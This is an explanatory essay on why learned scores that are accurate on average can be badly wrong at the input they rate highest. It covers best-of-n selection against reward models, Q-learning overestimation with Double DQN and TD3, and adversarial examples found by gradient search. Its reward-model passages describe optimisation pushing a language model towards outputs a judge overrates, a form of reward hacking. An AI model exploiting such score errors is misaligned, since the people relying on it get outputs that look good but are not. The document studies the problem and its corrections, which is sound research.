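# Why a learned value function can be accurate on average and wrong at the input it rates highest

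## Average error and the error at the selected input

Many computer systems choose between options using a function trained to predict how good each option is. A chess program rates positions by the chance of winning. A reward model, used to train language models, rates answers by how much people would approve of them. In protein design, a network rates candidate sequences by a property that a laboratory could measure directly, but slowly and at some cost. Each of these functions is a learned score. The options it rates are its inputs, and the true value of an input is the quantity the score should predict, such as the result of the game or how strongly the protein binds to its target.

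Training starts from inputs whose true value someone has already found out. An algorithm adjusts the parameters of the function until its output lies close to those values, and the developer then checks the result on a held-out test set, meaning further examples that played no part in the training. The usual summary of that check is the mean squared difference between score and true value. It estimates an average over one particular distribution, the one from which the examples came, which is the reference distribution. For a chess program this might be the positions in a collection of recorded games. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, a theoretical study of reward models, take it to be the answers that a language model ordinarily writes to a given prompt. Write s(x) for the learned score of input x, v(x) for its true value and q(x) for its probability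 under the reference distribution. Then, summing over all x,

average error = Σ q(x) · (s(x) − v(x))²

A system that chooses by the score searches for the argmax, the input with the highest score, and returns that input or the best one it can find. This is the selected input, and the shortfall is the learned score minus the true value there. An average error weights each input by how often it occurs, whereas the shortfall is the error at a single input. The errors also help determine which input is selected, since the same error that makes an overrated input a bad choice raises its rank, and badly underrated inputs rarely rank highest.

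Even when a small network has plenty of training data, its largest error can be far greater than its average error. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 points of a wavy function of one variable. Its mean absolute error was 0.0028, while its largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as large.

### A million candidates

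Suppose a model scores a million candidates, all equally likely under the reference distribution, with true values between 0 and 1. Its scores are exact for all but ten candidates, each of which it scores at 2 although its true value is 0.

Ten squared errors of 4 give a mean squared error of 0.00004 over a million candidates. A developer will probably measure an error of exactly zero, because a test set of 10,000 random candidates has about a 90% chance (0.99999^10,000) of containing none of the ten. Yet the argmax is always one of the ten, since no other candidate scores above 1. The shortfall is 2, and the selected input is as bad as any of the million candidates.

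If true values never exceed 1, a score of 2 is easy to identify as an error, but capping every score at 1 would only partly correct it. Ten worthless candidates would then score 1, level with or above every other candidate, and the true value of each would still be 1 below its score.

Finding and correcting the bad ratings by random checks is also slow. Correcting nine of the ten cuts the average error tenfold, to 0.000004, but leaves the shortfall of a full search at 2. Finding all ten takes about 2.9 million random draws on average, more than there are candidates. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse the same problem in a language model that writes a bad output with some small probability ε, spread evenly over K different bad outputs. An automated judge overrates every bad output by the same margin, but its mean squared error is proportional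 to ε, so it looks well calibrated. They prove that if people label the model's ordinary outputs, the number of labels needed to make the judge safe grows roughly as (K/ε) · log K, whereas a sampling scheme aimed at the outputs that training might favour needs roughly K · log K. The proof assumes that a label corrects the judge only on that output, which is pessimistic because a judge corrected on one bad output would normally improve on similar ones.

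### The strength of the search

Nobody can score every possible answer to a prompt, so practical searches score only some of them. The simplest method, best-of-n, draws n candidates from the reference distribution and keeps the one with the highest learned score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-n returns a particular candidate. It is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the share of the reference distribution that scores no higher than the candidate and G is the share that scores strictly lower. Their formula assumes that no two candidates tie, but it also gives the probability of returning one of the ten overrated candidates, with F = 1 and G = 0.99999.

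With n = 1,000, the chance of drawing at least one of the ten is about 1%, and with n = 100,000 it is 63%. The expected shortfall is twice that chance, or 0.02 and 1.26 respectively. If the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a candidate picked at random is worth 0.5 on average. The candidate the model rates highest averages 0.99 when chosen from 1,000 candidates and 0.37 when chosen from 100,000. Searching 100,000 candidates therefore gives a worse average result than picking at random, even though the model and its test error are the same in both searches.

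Training a language model against a score is also a search, and its strength can also be varied. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that training multiplies the probability of each output by e raised to β times its score, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. β measures how strongly training optimises for the score. Suppose a model writes a bad output once in 100,000 times, and a judge scores bad outputs one point above good ones. At β = 5, bad outputs make up 0.15% of what the trained model writes. They reach half at about β = 11.5 and 99% at β = 16. Because their share stays small over a wide range of β, the sharp rise is hard to foresee from runs with weaker optimisation.

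### From average error to error under selection

The average error does limit what can go wrong, provided that one also knows how far the selecting procedure departs from the reference distribution. Let p(x) be the probability that the procedure selects x. A rule that assigns such probabilities is a policy. The density ratio p(x)/q(x) is how many times likelier x is under the policy than under the reference distribution. Averaged over the inputs that the policy chooses, it gives the coverage coefficient:

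C = Σ p(x) · p(x)/q(x)

C equals 1 when the policy samples from the reference distribution, and it is large when the policy favours inputs that are rare in that distribution.

Now write e(x) for the absolute error |s(x) − v(x)|. The expected error under the policy is Σ p(x) · e(x). If p is zero wherever q is zero, this is the same as

Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · e(x)

which is an average, over the reference distribution, of a product of two quantities. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the square root of the product of the two mean squares. The mean square of e(x) is the average error. The mean square of the density ratio is Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)]², and since one factor of q cancels, this is C. Therefore

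expected error under the policy ≤ √(C · average error)

The expected shortfall is at most the expected absolute error, so the same limit applies to it. Huang and colleagues rely on this step for much of their analysis, and *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) uses it to bound regret, the true value lost relative to a comparison policy, in terms of a reward model's estimation error.

In the million-candidate example, a policy that picks evenly among the ten gives each a probability of 0.1, compared with 0.000001 under the reference distribution. The density ratio is 100,000 on each, so C is 100,000 and the limit is √(100,000 × 0.00004) = 2, which equals the shortfall. The inequality is tight because the error and the density ratio are both constant on the ten and zero everywhere else. If a search instead breaks the tie by returning the same one of the ten every time, C is 1,000,000 and the limit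 rises to 6.3, while the shortfall stays at 2.

For best-of-n there is no need to work out the policy in detail, because its density ratio never exceeds n. Huang and colleagues prove this with a comparison. Draw n candidates and return one of them at random: the result follows the reference distribution, and each draw had a chance of 1/n of being the one returned. Best-of-n replaces that 1/n with a 1 or a 0, so no candidate can become more than n times likelier. An average of ratios that are all at most n is itself at most n, so C ≤ n and

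expected shortfall of best-of-n ≤ √(n · average error)

This gives 0.2 for n = 1,000 and 2 for n = 100,000, against actual expected shortfalls of 0.02 and 1.26.

The factor of ten at n = 1,000 comes from knowing only the average error. For every n, Huang and colleagues construct an arrangement of errors that harms the search more than ten errors of size 2 do. In it, a top-rated answer has probability 1/(2n), and the model overrates it by √(n · average error), up to a maximum of 1. With a million candidates and n = 1,000, that means 500 candidates overrated by 0.2 each. They contribute 0.00002 to the average error, half of what the original ten contribute. Best-of-1,000 includes at least one of them 39% of the time, so the expected shortfall is about 0.08, four times the figure for the ten. A developer who has measured only the average error therefore cannot rule out a shortfall that grows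 with the square root of n.

### Noise, rare errors and missing data

An average error of 0.00004 can also come from random noise that shifts each candidate's score up or down by a small independent amount, with a standard deviation of √0.00004, about 0.0063. Selection still favours candidates with positive errors, so there is still a shortfall, but it grows very slowly with the number of candidates, n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the classical result that the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution is on average at most √(2 log n). Multiplying this bound by 0.0063 gives an upper limit on the expected shortfall, whatever the true values are. The table compares this limit with the case of ten rare errors, which has the same average error.

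| Candidates drawn | Chance of meeting one of the ten | Expected shortfall, ten rare errors | Limit from Cauchy–Schwarz | Limit on expected shortfall, normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.024 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1.26 | 2 | 0.030 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 2.00 | 6.3 | 0.033 |

With a thousand draws, the two forms of error cause about the same loss, but with a million, the rare errors cause at least sixty times as much as the other form. This comparison assumes a normal distribution, which produces few values far from the mean, and independent errors. A trained network's errors on similar inputs tend to be correlated.

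A bound on the largest error at any input would also limit the shortfall at the selected input, even when large errors are rare. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a regret bound that grows with the reward model's largest error. But it is hard to guarantee from data that the largest error is small. Berner and colleagues ask how many sample points any algorithm would need to reproduce every network of a given architecture to a set accuracy at every input. The number grows exponentially with both the number of input variables and the number of layers, even if the algorithm uses earlier samples to choose later ones. With 15 input variables, seven layers and an accuracy of about 0.001, it exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. For accuracy on average, the number need only grow polynomially with the number of input variables.

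This result concerns the hardest function in a very large class, and Berner and colleagues note that an algorithm with prior knowledge of the target may do far better. It also counts both overestimates and underestimates, while a search for the maximum suffers mainly from overestimates. It does rule out a general promise that ordinary training, given a realistic amount of data, will remove the isolated spots where the error is large. Berner and colleagues link these spots to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a network misjudges them.

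The inequality gives no limit if the search can return an input outside the reference distribution. In the example, the density ratio for an item that is not among the million has a zero in the denominator, so C is infinite. Even if the model were exact on all million items, making its average error zero, the shortfall on the outside item could be any size.

Neural networks tend to be less reliable where training data are sparse. In *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) studied networks that divide their input space into regions and compute a separate linear function in each. They note that in deep networks a test input nearly always falls in a region with no training examples, so its prediction depends on what the network learned in other regions. They derived an upper limit on the error that rises as training examples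 near the input (in the network's internal representation) become scarcer, and used it to rank test images, some of them from data sets the network had never seen. Discarding the images with the highest limits raised accuracy on the rest by up to 20 percentage points, averaged over cut-off levels. A much simpler measure, the spread of the network's output over the possible classes, identified the unreliable cases nearly as well. People had collected these test images, whereas an optimiser generates its own inputs. For a protein of 100 amino acids, it can propose any of more than 10^130 possible sequences.

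## The highest of several noisy estimates, 1974 to 2018

Economists and decision analysts had already described the shortfall that ordinary noise causes. In 1974 Keith Brown linked an apparent bias in companies' revenue forecasts for investment projects to the companies' use of those forecasts to choose projects. Harrison and March (1984) used the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between a chosen option's outcome and its estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its present name and argued that decision analysts, who estimate the value of a client's options, did not appreciate it well enough.

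### Why the highest estimate is too high

An estimate is unbiased if its errors would average zero over many repetitions of the analysis. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that choosing the highest of several unbiased estimates still leads to disappointment on average. Call the option with the highest true value the best option. Then

shortfall = highest estimate − true value of the selected option

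≥ highest estimate − true value of the best option

≥ estimate of the best option − true value of the best option

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than the best one, and the second because no estimate exceeds the highest. The last line averages zero because the best option's estimate is unbiased. The average shortfall therefore cannot be negative, and it is positive if noise ever gives another option a higher estimate than the best one.

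The average shortfall depends partly on whether the errors are independent. Suppose two options have equal value, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is 1 too high 75% of the time and 1 too low 25% of the time, so the average shortfall is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the two errors are always the same, the average shortfall is zero. Smith and Winkler expected real errors to be positively correlated, because estimates for different options often share an input. For example, several plans for developing one oil field may all rely on the same guess about how much oil it holds.

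Their best-known example has three options, all worth exactly zero, whose estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the selected option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. This average shortfall rises to 1.54 with ten options and about 2 with thirty. The same calculation gives 3.2 for a thousand options and 4.9 for a million. The shortfall grows this slowly because an error above 3 standard deviations occurs only about once in 740 draws, and one above 5 about once in 3.5 million.

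Equal true values are the worst case for this kind of noise. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the best one has the highest estimate 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler originally reported an average shortfall of 0.22 in this case. In a correction to their article (Smith and Winkler, 2007), they raised it to 0.54 after a consultant, Tim Nieman, pointed out a problem that they traced to their simulation. For options two units apart, they corrected the figure from 0.05 to 0.21. Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years later, still give the old numbers.

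The old figure of 0.22 is the average amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the true value of the best option. By direct calculation, the highest estimate averages 1.22, while the best option is worth 1. But the selected option is worth only 0.68 on average, because it is not always the best one, so the shortfall is 1.22 − 0.68 = 0.54.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate before ranking the options, using Bayes' rule. It requires a prior, meaning a distribution for what options of this sort tend to be worth, fixed before looking at the estimates. Suppose true values v follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and an estimate s equals v plus an independent normal error with variance σ². Given s, the probability density of v is proportional to

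exp(−(v − m)²/2τ²) · exp(−(s − v)²/2σ²)

This is again a normal curve, so its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (v − m)/τ² = (s − v)/σ², and solving for v gives

adjusted value = m + w · (s − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The weight w is the prior variance divided by the total variance. In this adjustment, which statisticians call shrinkage, a precise estimate has a weight near 1 and hardly moves, while a noisy one moves most of the way to the prior mean.

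Suppose the prior has mean 5 and standard deviation 3. One option has an estimate of 10 with an error standard deviation of 1, so its weight w is 9/10 and its adjusted value is 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5. Another has an estimate of 12 with an error standard deviation of 5, so its weight is 9/34, about 0.26, and its adjusted value is about 6.9. The adjustment puts the option with the lower estimate ahead.

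If the model is right, the selected option's adjusted value is correct on average however many options there are. The adjusted value is the mean true value of all the options that would have produced that estimate. If the choice depends only on the estimates, the fact that an option came first adds no information about its true value, so selection requires no further correction. When every option has the same prior and the same noise, w is the same for all of them, so shrinkage improves the forecast without changing the ranking or the choice.

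The remedy depends equally on accurate noise levels and an accurate prior. If the analyst wrongly believes that the second estimate also has an error of 1, its adjusted value becomes 11.3, and the analyst chooses it and is disappointed by 4.4 on average. If the prior standard deviation is set above about 7.7 instead of 3, the second option ranks first again even when its noise is stated correctly. A mistake in the prior mean affects the noisiest options most, because the prior mean has weight 1 − w in the adjusted value, which is 0.1 for the first option and 0.74 for the second.

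Assuming normal noise can also make shrinkage useless against rare errors. In the earlier example of a million candidates, ten worthless ones scored 2 and the average squared error was 0.00004. True values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12, so the formula gives a weight of 0.9995 and reduces a score of 2 to 1.999. The ten worthless candidates stay at the top, still overestimated by almost 2. An analyst who knew that errors were rare and huge would treat a score of 2 differently.

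Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay recommending the Bayesian method, asked where the prior should come from. An organisation that has evaluated many similar options can estimate one from its own record, but for a new kind of option there may be no record. Ben-Haim has the same worry and suggests setting a minimum acceptable value, then choosing the option whose estimate can be wrong by the largest multiple of its stated error before the value falls below that minimum. With a minimum of 7, the estimate of 10 can be wrong by three times its stated error and the estimate of 12 by only one. This rule needs no prior, but it still requires correctly judged error sizes, and the choice can change with the minimum.

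### When the maximum feeds back into training

So far, each overestimate has affected a single decision. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, overestimates can also become training data. In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) identified this as one reason neural networks often failed when researchers combined them with Q-learning, a method Watkins introduced in 1989.

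Q-learning trains a function Q(s, a) to predict the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The total counts a reward that arrives k steps later at γᵏ times its size, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In the terms used here, Q is a learned score whose inputs are pairs of a state and an action. When the program takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it makes the update

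Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. Most versions move Q(s, a) only part of the way towards the right-hand side, which is the target. The true future reward is unknown at this point, so the program substitutes its own estimate for the next state. Using one estimate to train another is known as bootstrapping, and here the substituted estimate is always the highest one.

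Thrun and Schwartz calculated the resulting bias for a state s′ with n actions of equal true value, assuming independent errors spread evenly between −e and e. For any x in that range, a single error is below x with probability (1 + x/e)/2. Call this probability y. All n errors are below x with probability yⁿ, so the density of the largest, in terms of y, is n·yⁿ⁻¹. Since x = e(2y − 1), the average of the largest error is

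c = ∫ e(2y − 1) · n·yⁿ⁻¹ dy = e · (2n/(n + 1) − 1) = e(n − 1)/(n + 1)

with y running from 0 to 1. The update multiplies this by the discount factor, so the target is too high by γc on average. If some actions are clearly worse than others the bias is smaller. Thrun and Schwartz expected it to be near its maximum in navigation, where many small movements are about equally good, and nearer zero in games with few good moves.

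A bias of γc can stop a program from reaching its goal. Thrun and Schwartz considered tasks whose only reward is 1, given on reaching the goal. Correct values shrink by a factor of γ with each step away from the goal, so the program reaches it by moving towards higher values. The action that enters the goal is worth 1. If every update adds the maximum bias, the action before it gets a value of γ(1 + c). This must not exceed 1 if values are to rise towards the goal, so learning should fail if γ is greater than 1/(1 + c).

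With e = 0.1 and five actions, c is 0.067 and the limit on γ is 0.9375. At γ = 0.98, the action one step before the goal would get a value of 1.045. Values would keep rising with distance from the goal, towards a limit of γc/(1 − γ), about 3.3. The program would then give its highest values to the states furthest from the goal, whose correct values are close to zero.

Reducing γ is only a partial answer, because on a long path it makes all the distant values tiny. Thrun and Schwartz also analysed a case in which the program has learned every value on a path of L steps correctly except the first. The first two correct values are γᴸ and γᴸ⁻¹, and the gap between them must be at least γc to survive one biased update. The requirement is

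γᴸ⁻² · (1 − γ) ≥ c

The left side is largest at γ = (L − 2)/(L − 1). For a path of 60 steps, its maximum is 0.0063, so with five actions e has to be below 0.00943, or less than 1% of the reward for reaching the goal. With e = 0.1, a path of seven steps needs a discount factor between about 0.82 and 0.85, and no discount factor works for eight steps.

These predictions are for unfavourable cases, with independent errors and deterministic actions. Thrun and Schwartz compared them with results from a simulated robot that had five actions and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 1 for hitting an obstacle. They tried six ways of representing Q. The best, which fitted local polynomials to stored examples, learned well at moderate discount factors but failed completely at 0.98. Two of the neural networks never did better than random behaviour. In another network, the learned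 values were often 10 or more above their targets, although no correct value could exceed 1, the largest reward.

The failure at high discount factors agrees with the theory, but Thrun and Schwartz's evidence that overestimation caused it came mostly from looking at the learned values. They did not run the same learner with the bias removed. They suggested ways to reduce the bias, such as replacing some estimates in the target with rewards actually received, or subtracting a rough guess at the bias. They also suggested making the function predict low values where training examples are sparse, an early form of pessimism.

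### One estimate to choose and another to evaluate

The bias arises because the same errors affect both which option ranks highest and what value it receives. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) showed that separating the choice of option from the estimate of its value removes the bias. The method divides the data at random into two halves and estimates the value of every option from each half. It chooses the option with the highest estimate in the first half, then uses that option's estimate from the second. Errors in the second half had no influence on the choice, so this estimate is unbiased for the chosen option.

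Q-learning, however, requires the value of the best option, and the chosen option may be worse. With options worth −1, 0 and 1, and unit noise in each half's estimates, the second half's estimate of the chosen option averages 0.68, which is 0.32 below the best option's value. The ordinary maximum averages 0.22 above it. In this case, the double estimator therefore replaces an overestimate with a larger underestimate. The underestimate disappears if all the options are equally good, because any choice is then a best one.

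In double Q-learning, the program keeps two value functions, A and B, and picks one at random to update at each step. To update A, it finds the action with the highest A value in the next state and uses B's value for that action in the target. To update B, it reverses the roles. Van Hasselt proved that both functions converge to the correct values if the program stores them in a table and tries every action in every state infinitely often.

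He tested the method on roulette, with 170 possible bets and an option to stop playing, worth $0. Nearly every one-dollar bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 updates to each action, ordinary Q-learning with a standard schedule of step sizes valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A schedule with larger steps gave values of about $9.60. Double Q-learning came close to the correct values much sooner. Roulette is an extreme test because its payouts are very noisy and it has 170 nearly equal options.

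Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that a powerful network can overestimate the value of its highest-rated action even in a game without randomness. They fitted polynomials to exact values at a limited number of states, choosing different states for each of ten equally good actions. The polynomials were wrong between the sampled states, and the highest of the ten was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible polynomials matched every sample exactly but had larger overestimates elsewhere.

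They also proved a lower limit on the overestimate. Suppose a state has m equally good actions whose estimation errors add up to zero and have a mean square of M. The highest estimate is then too high by at least √(M/(m − 1)), even if the errors are correlated. With five actions and a mean squared error of 0.01, the overestimate is at least 0.05, and at most 0.22 by the Cauchy–Schwarz limit for picking one of five equally likely inputs.

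The method they proposed, Double DQN, is a small change to DQN, a deep network that DeepMind had trained to play Atari video games from the screen image. DQN already uses two sets of parameters. Training changes the online network continually, while a target network, copied from it every 10,000 steps, supplies the values for the targets. In DQN the target network both selects the next action and evaluates it. Double DQN selects with the online network and evaluates with the target network:

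target = r + γ · Q_target(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q_online(s′, a)

DQN overestimated values in all 49 games that van Hasselt and colleagues tested. With every other setting unchanged, Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. In the games Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell just as its value estimates rose sharply, and Double DQN was far more stable.

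Overestimation did not always hurt performance. DQN played Pong optimally while slightly overestimating its expected return, and adding the same amount to every action's value would not change the ranking of actions. In Centipede, the score fell from 63% to 21% with the correction for overestimation.

### The smaller of two estimates

A robot that can apply any force at each joint has infinitely many actions, so a program cannot list their values and take the largest. Actor-critic methods instead train a second network, the actor, to output an action. The critic, which is the learned Q function, estimates the value of that action, and training adjusts the actor to raise that estimate. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) found in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that these gradual adjustments also cause overestimation.

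Double DQN hardly helped, because the actor changed so slowly that the current and target networks gave nearly the same ratings. Using two actors, each with its own critic, worked better. But the critics learned from the same stored experience and contributed to each other's targets, so their errors were not independent. In some states the second critic rated the first actor's action even higher than the first critic did.

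Their algorithm, TD3, therefore uses the smaller of the two ratings:

target = r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

Here a′ is the actor's action in the next state plus a little random noise, which makes the target less sensitive to a narrow peak in the ratings. Both critics train towards this target. The actor trains on the first critic alone, half as often as the critics train.

Taking a minimum lowers the estimates. For a fixed action and two independent normal errors, the smaller rating is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low. Fujimoto and colleagues considered underestimation much less harmful than overestimation. Training moves the actor towards overrated actions, whose values then enter later targets, and away from underrated ones. The minimum also favours actions whose ratings vary little, since noisier ratings have a lower expected minimum.

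They compared ways of computing the target on four simulated bodies that learn to move. Every version includes the added noise and the slower actor updates. The table gives average returns over ten training runs.

| Value used in the target | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, no correction | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double DQN | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
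| Double Q-learning | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Minimum of two critics (TD3) | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |

Taking the minimum multiplied the return on Ant by almost five. It made no improvement on HalfCheetah, where Double DQN had the highest average. Removing either the noise or the slower actor updates cut the return on Hopper to about 2,400, so part of the gain there depended on those other changes.

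Underestimation can also hold a learner back, as in a two-state task that Ren, Zhu and colleagues constructed in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021). The second state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, which is worth 100 at γ = 0.99. In the first state, the learner can move to the second and receive 1, or stay and receive slightly more. Always staying is worth 110. Each estimate has an error of up to 1 in either direction.

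Suppose the program currently values the first state at 100.16. Staying then appears to be worth 100.26 and moving 100. This difference is much smaller than the noise, so the program selects staying only 62% of the time. Because the double estimator evaluates the selected action without bias, the new value is on average 0.62 × 100.26 + 0.38 × 100, which is 100.16 again, still nearly 10 too low. An estimator that overestimates would have raised the value and made staying look better. Ren and colleagues show that the minimum of two critics can stall similarly in a slightly different task. They compare such values to saddle points, where an optimiser can remain for a long time, though noise may eventually move it away.

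### Whether the corrections are still needed

*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) compared predicted returns with the returns agents achieved in 57 Atari games, and found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of them. Double DQN's target network is an old copy of its online network, so the two share many errors. The paper's alternative trains two sets of Q values, with a shared network body and separate output layers, and uses each set to evaluate actions for the other's targets. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and scored higher in 47. Its average score over the middle half of the results was 31% higher.

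Using two entirely separate networks lowered the estimates so much that they were often too low, and reduced the improvement over Double DQN to 23%. In a trial on 11 games, also giving each network its own store of experience lowered the estimates further and substantially harmed performance. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that reducing overestimation does not necessarily improve play, because the changes that reduce it also affect how well the networks learn. The new method makes half as many updates as Double DQN, but this does not seem to explain its advantage, since halving Double DQN's updates did not improve its performance.

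On this evidence, correcting the maximum still helps in Atari games, though the best amount is less than the full correction. There is less evidence for continuous control. The thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still builds on TD3 and its two critics, which shows that the method remains in use but is little evidence of how much today's larger networks need it.

A second estimate helps only where its errors differ from the first's. Two critics trained on the same records can both overrate an action missing from those records, and the lower of their ratings may still be far too high.

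## Searching a network's inputs for high scores, from 2013

To train a network, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the output. The same method, backpropagation, also gives the effect of a small change in each input. Anyone who wants a higher score can therefore keep the parameters fixed and adjust the input:

x ← x + η · ∇s(x)

Here ∇s(x) is the gradient, a list of the score's rates of change with respect to each coordinate of x, and η is a small step size. Repeating this step is called gradient ascent. TD3 and similar methods use the same kind of gradient to adjust an actor towards actions its critic rates more highly.

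The score is the true value plus an error, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. Gradient ascent follows this sum and cannot separate the two parts. Random testing finds an error only if a sample lands on it, whereas each step of gradient ascent moves towards a higher score, even when the increase comes from the error.

### Altered images that look the same

An image classifier outputs a learned score for each class, such as "ostrich", whose true value is 1 if the image shows that class and 0 otherwise. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong class. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong class, keeping every pixel within its normal range. They succeeded with every image they tried on every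 network. Changes too small to notice made AlexNet, a large classifier, label every photograph in one set as an ostrich.

They also compared these changes with random noise. One of their networks for reading handwritten digits misread 1.54% of test images. Optimised changes with an average size of 0.065, where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, made it misread every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on those images, and noise of size 0.3 made it misread 4.3% of them.

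Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. They suggested that these pockets might lie close to virtually every image, as rational numbers lie close to every real number, but almost never appear in a test set. They said they did not know how common the pockets were.

Images altered to fool one network often fooled another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit data, then enlarged the changes optimised against each to a size of 0.1. When each network was tested on the images altered to fool the other, the error rates were 43% and 27%, compared with under 3% for random noise of that size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy later found that averaging twelve networks helped little, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Changes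 aimed at the average caused errors on 91.1% of digits, and changes aimed at only one of the twelve still caused the average to be wrong on 87.9%. Checking a network against a similar one is therefore a weak defence against this kind of search.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Take a linear score, s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, and change every coordinate by e, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every term then rises, and the score increases by

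e · Σ |wᵢ| = e · m · n

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. The size of the change to any one input stays at e however many inputs there are, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to n.

Suppose every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, the inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and e is 0.01.

| | 100 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
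| Standard deviation of the score over ordinary inputs | 1 | 31.6 |
| Typical effect of changing each input by 0.01 in a random direction | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Effect of changing each input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight | 0.1 | 100 |

With 100 inputs, the aligned change moves the score by a tenth of the score's standard deviation. With 100,000 inputs, it moves the score by more than three standard deviations, although each input still changes by only 1% of its own standard deviation. The random change moves the score by 1% of the score's standard deviation in both cases, because most of the small increases and decreases cancel.

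The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives 2|s|/Σ|wᵢ| as the change per input that reverses a linear score with weights wᵢ from s to −s. For a score one standard deviation from zero, this is 0.2 with 100 inputs and 0.0063 with 100,000. These figures depend on the inputs being independent. Neighbouring pixels in real images are not independent, so the effect there also depends on how the weights line up with common patterns.

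Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same idea to a network by using its gradient. Their fast gradient sign method changes every coordinate of the input by e in a single step, in whichever direction increases the network's loss. On handwritten digits with e = 0.25, which leaves the digits easy for people to read, a deep network misread 89.4% of the altered images and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. A linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on the altered ones. The linear model's failure is good evidence that adversarial examples do not require the complexity of a deep network.

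Goodfellow and colleagues also disputed the idea that the errors lie in scattered pockets. When they moved an image steadily along the gradient direction, the network gave wrong answers over a long continuous stretch. Random sampling can still fail to find these errors, because when a network has 100,000 inputs, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. A region can therefore be wide along the gradient and still be practically impossible to hit by chance.

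Under a strict version of the linear account, an image and its altered copy should lie in one region where the network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly. In the networks tested, the two lay in different regions, and the path between them was less linear than paths in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear account. But small changes can still add up across many regions if the gradient stays similar from one to the next. Tong, Cai and Serra (2024), in *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks*, cite earlier evidence that it usually does, and the success of a single gradient step also suggests this. The linear account is probably a useful approximation of how the score changes, though it doesn't explain why the weights have the values they do.

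### Patterns that predict well and break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the weights often reflect real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number f(x). With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is clearly positive, so that f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted small change to each image. Training to reduce average error rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

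"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) tested whether adversarial changes contain useful features. The researchers slightly altered photographs from CIFAR-10, a data set with ten classes, so that a trained network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, and then labelled it with that class. To a person, the photographs looked mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on them and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. If the changes had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new one should have done little better than the 10% expected from guessing. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training.

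In a second version, every image of a class was assigned the same wrong class. The patterns that people recognise now pointed consistently to the wrong answer, so a network that relied on them would score close to zero, but the new network scored 43.7%. Traces of robust features could have raised the score slightly in the random version, but they would have lowered it in this one.

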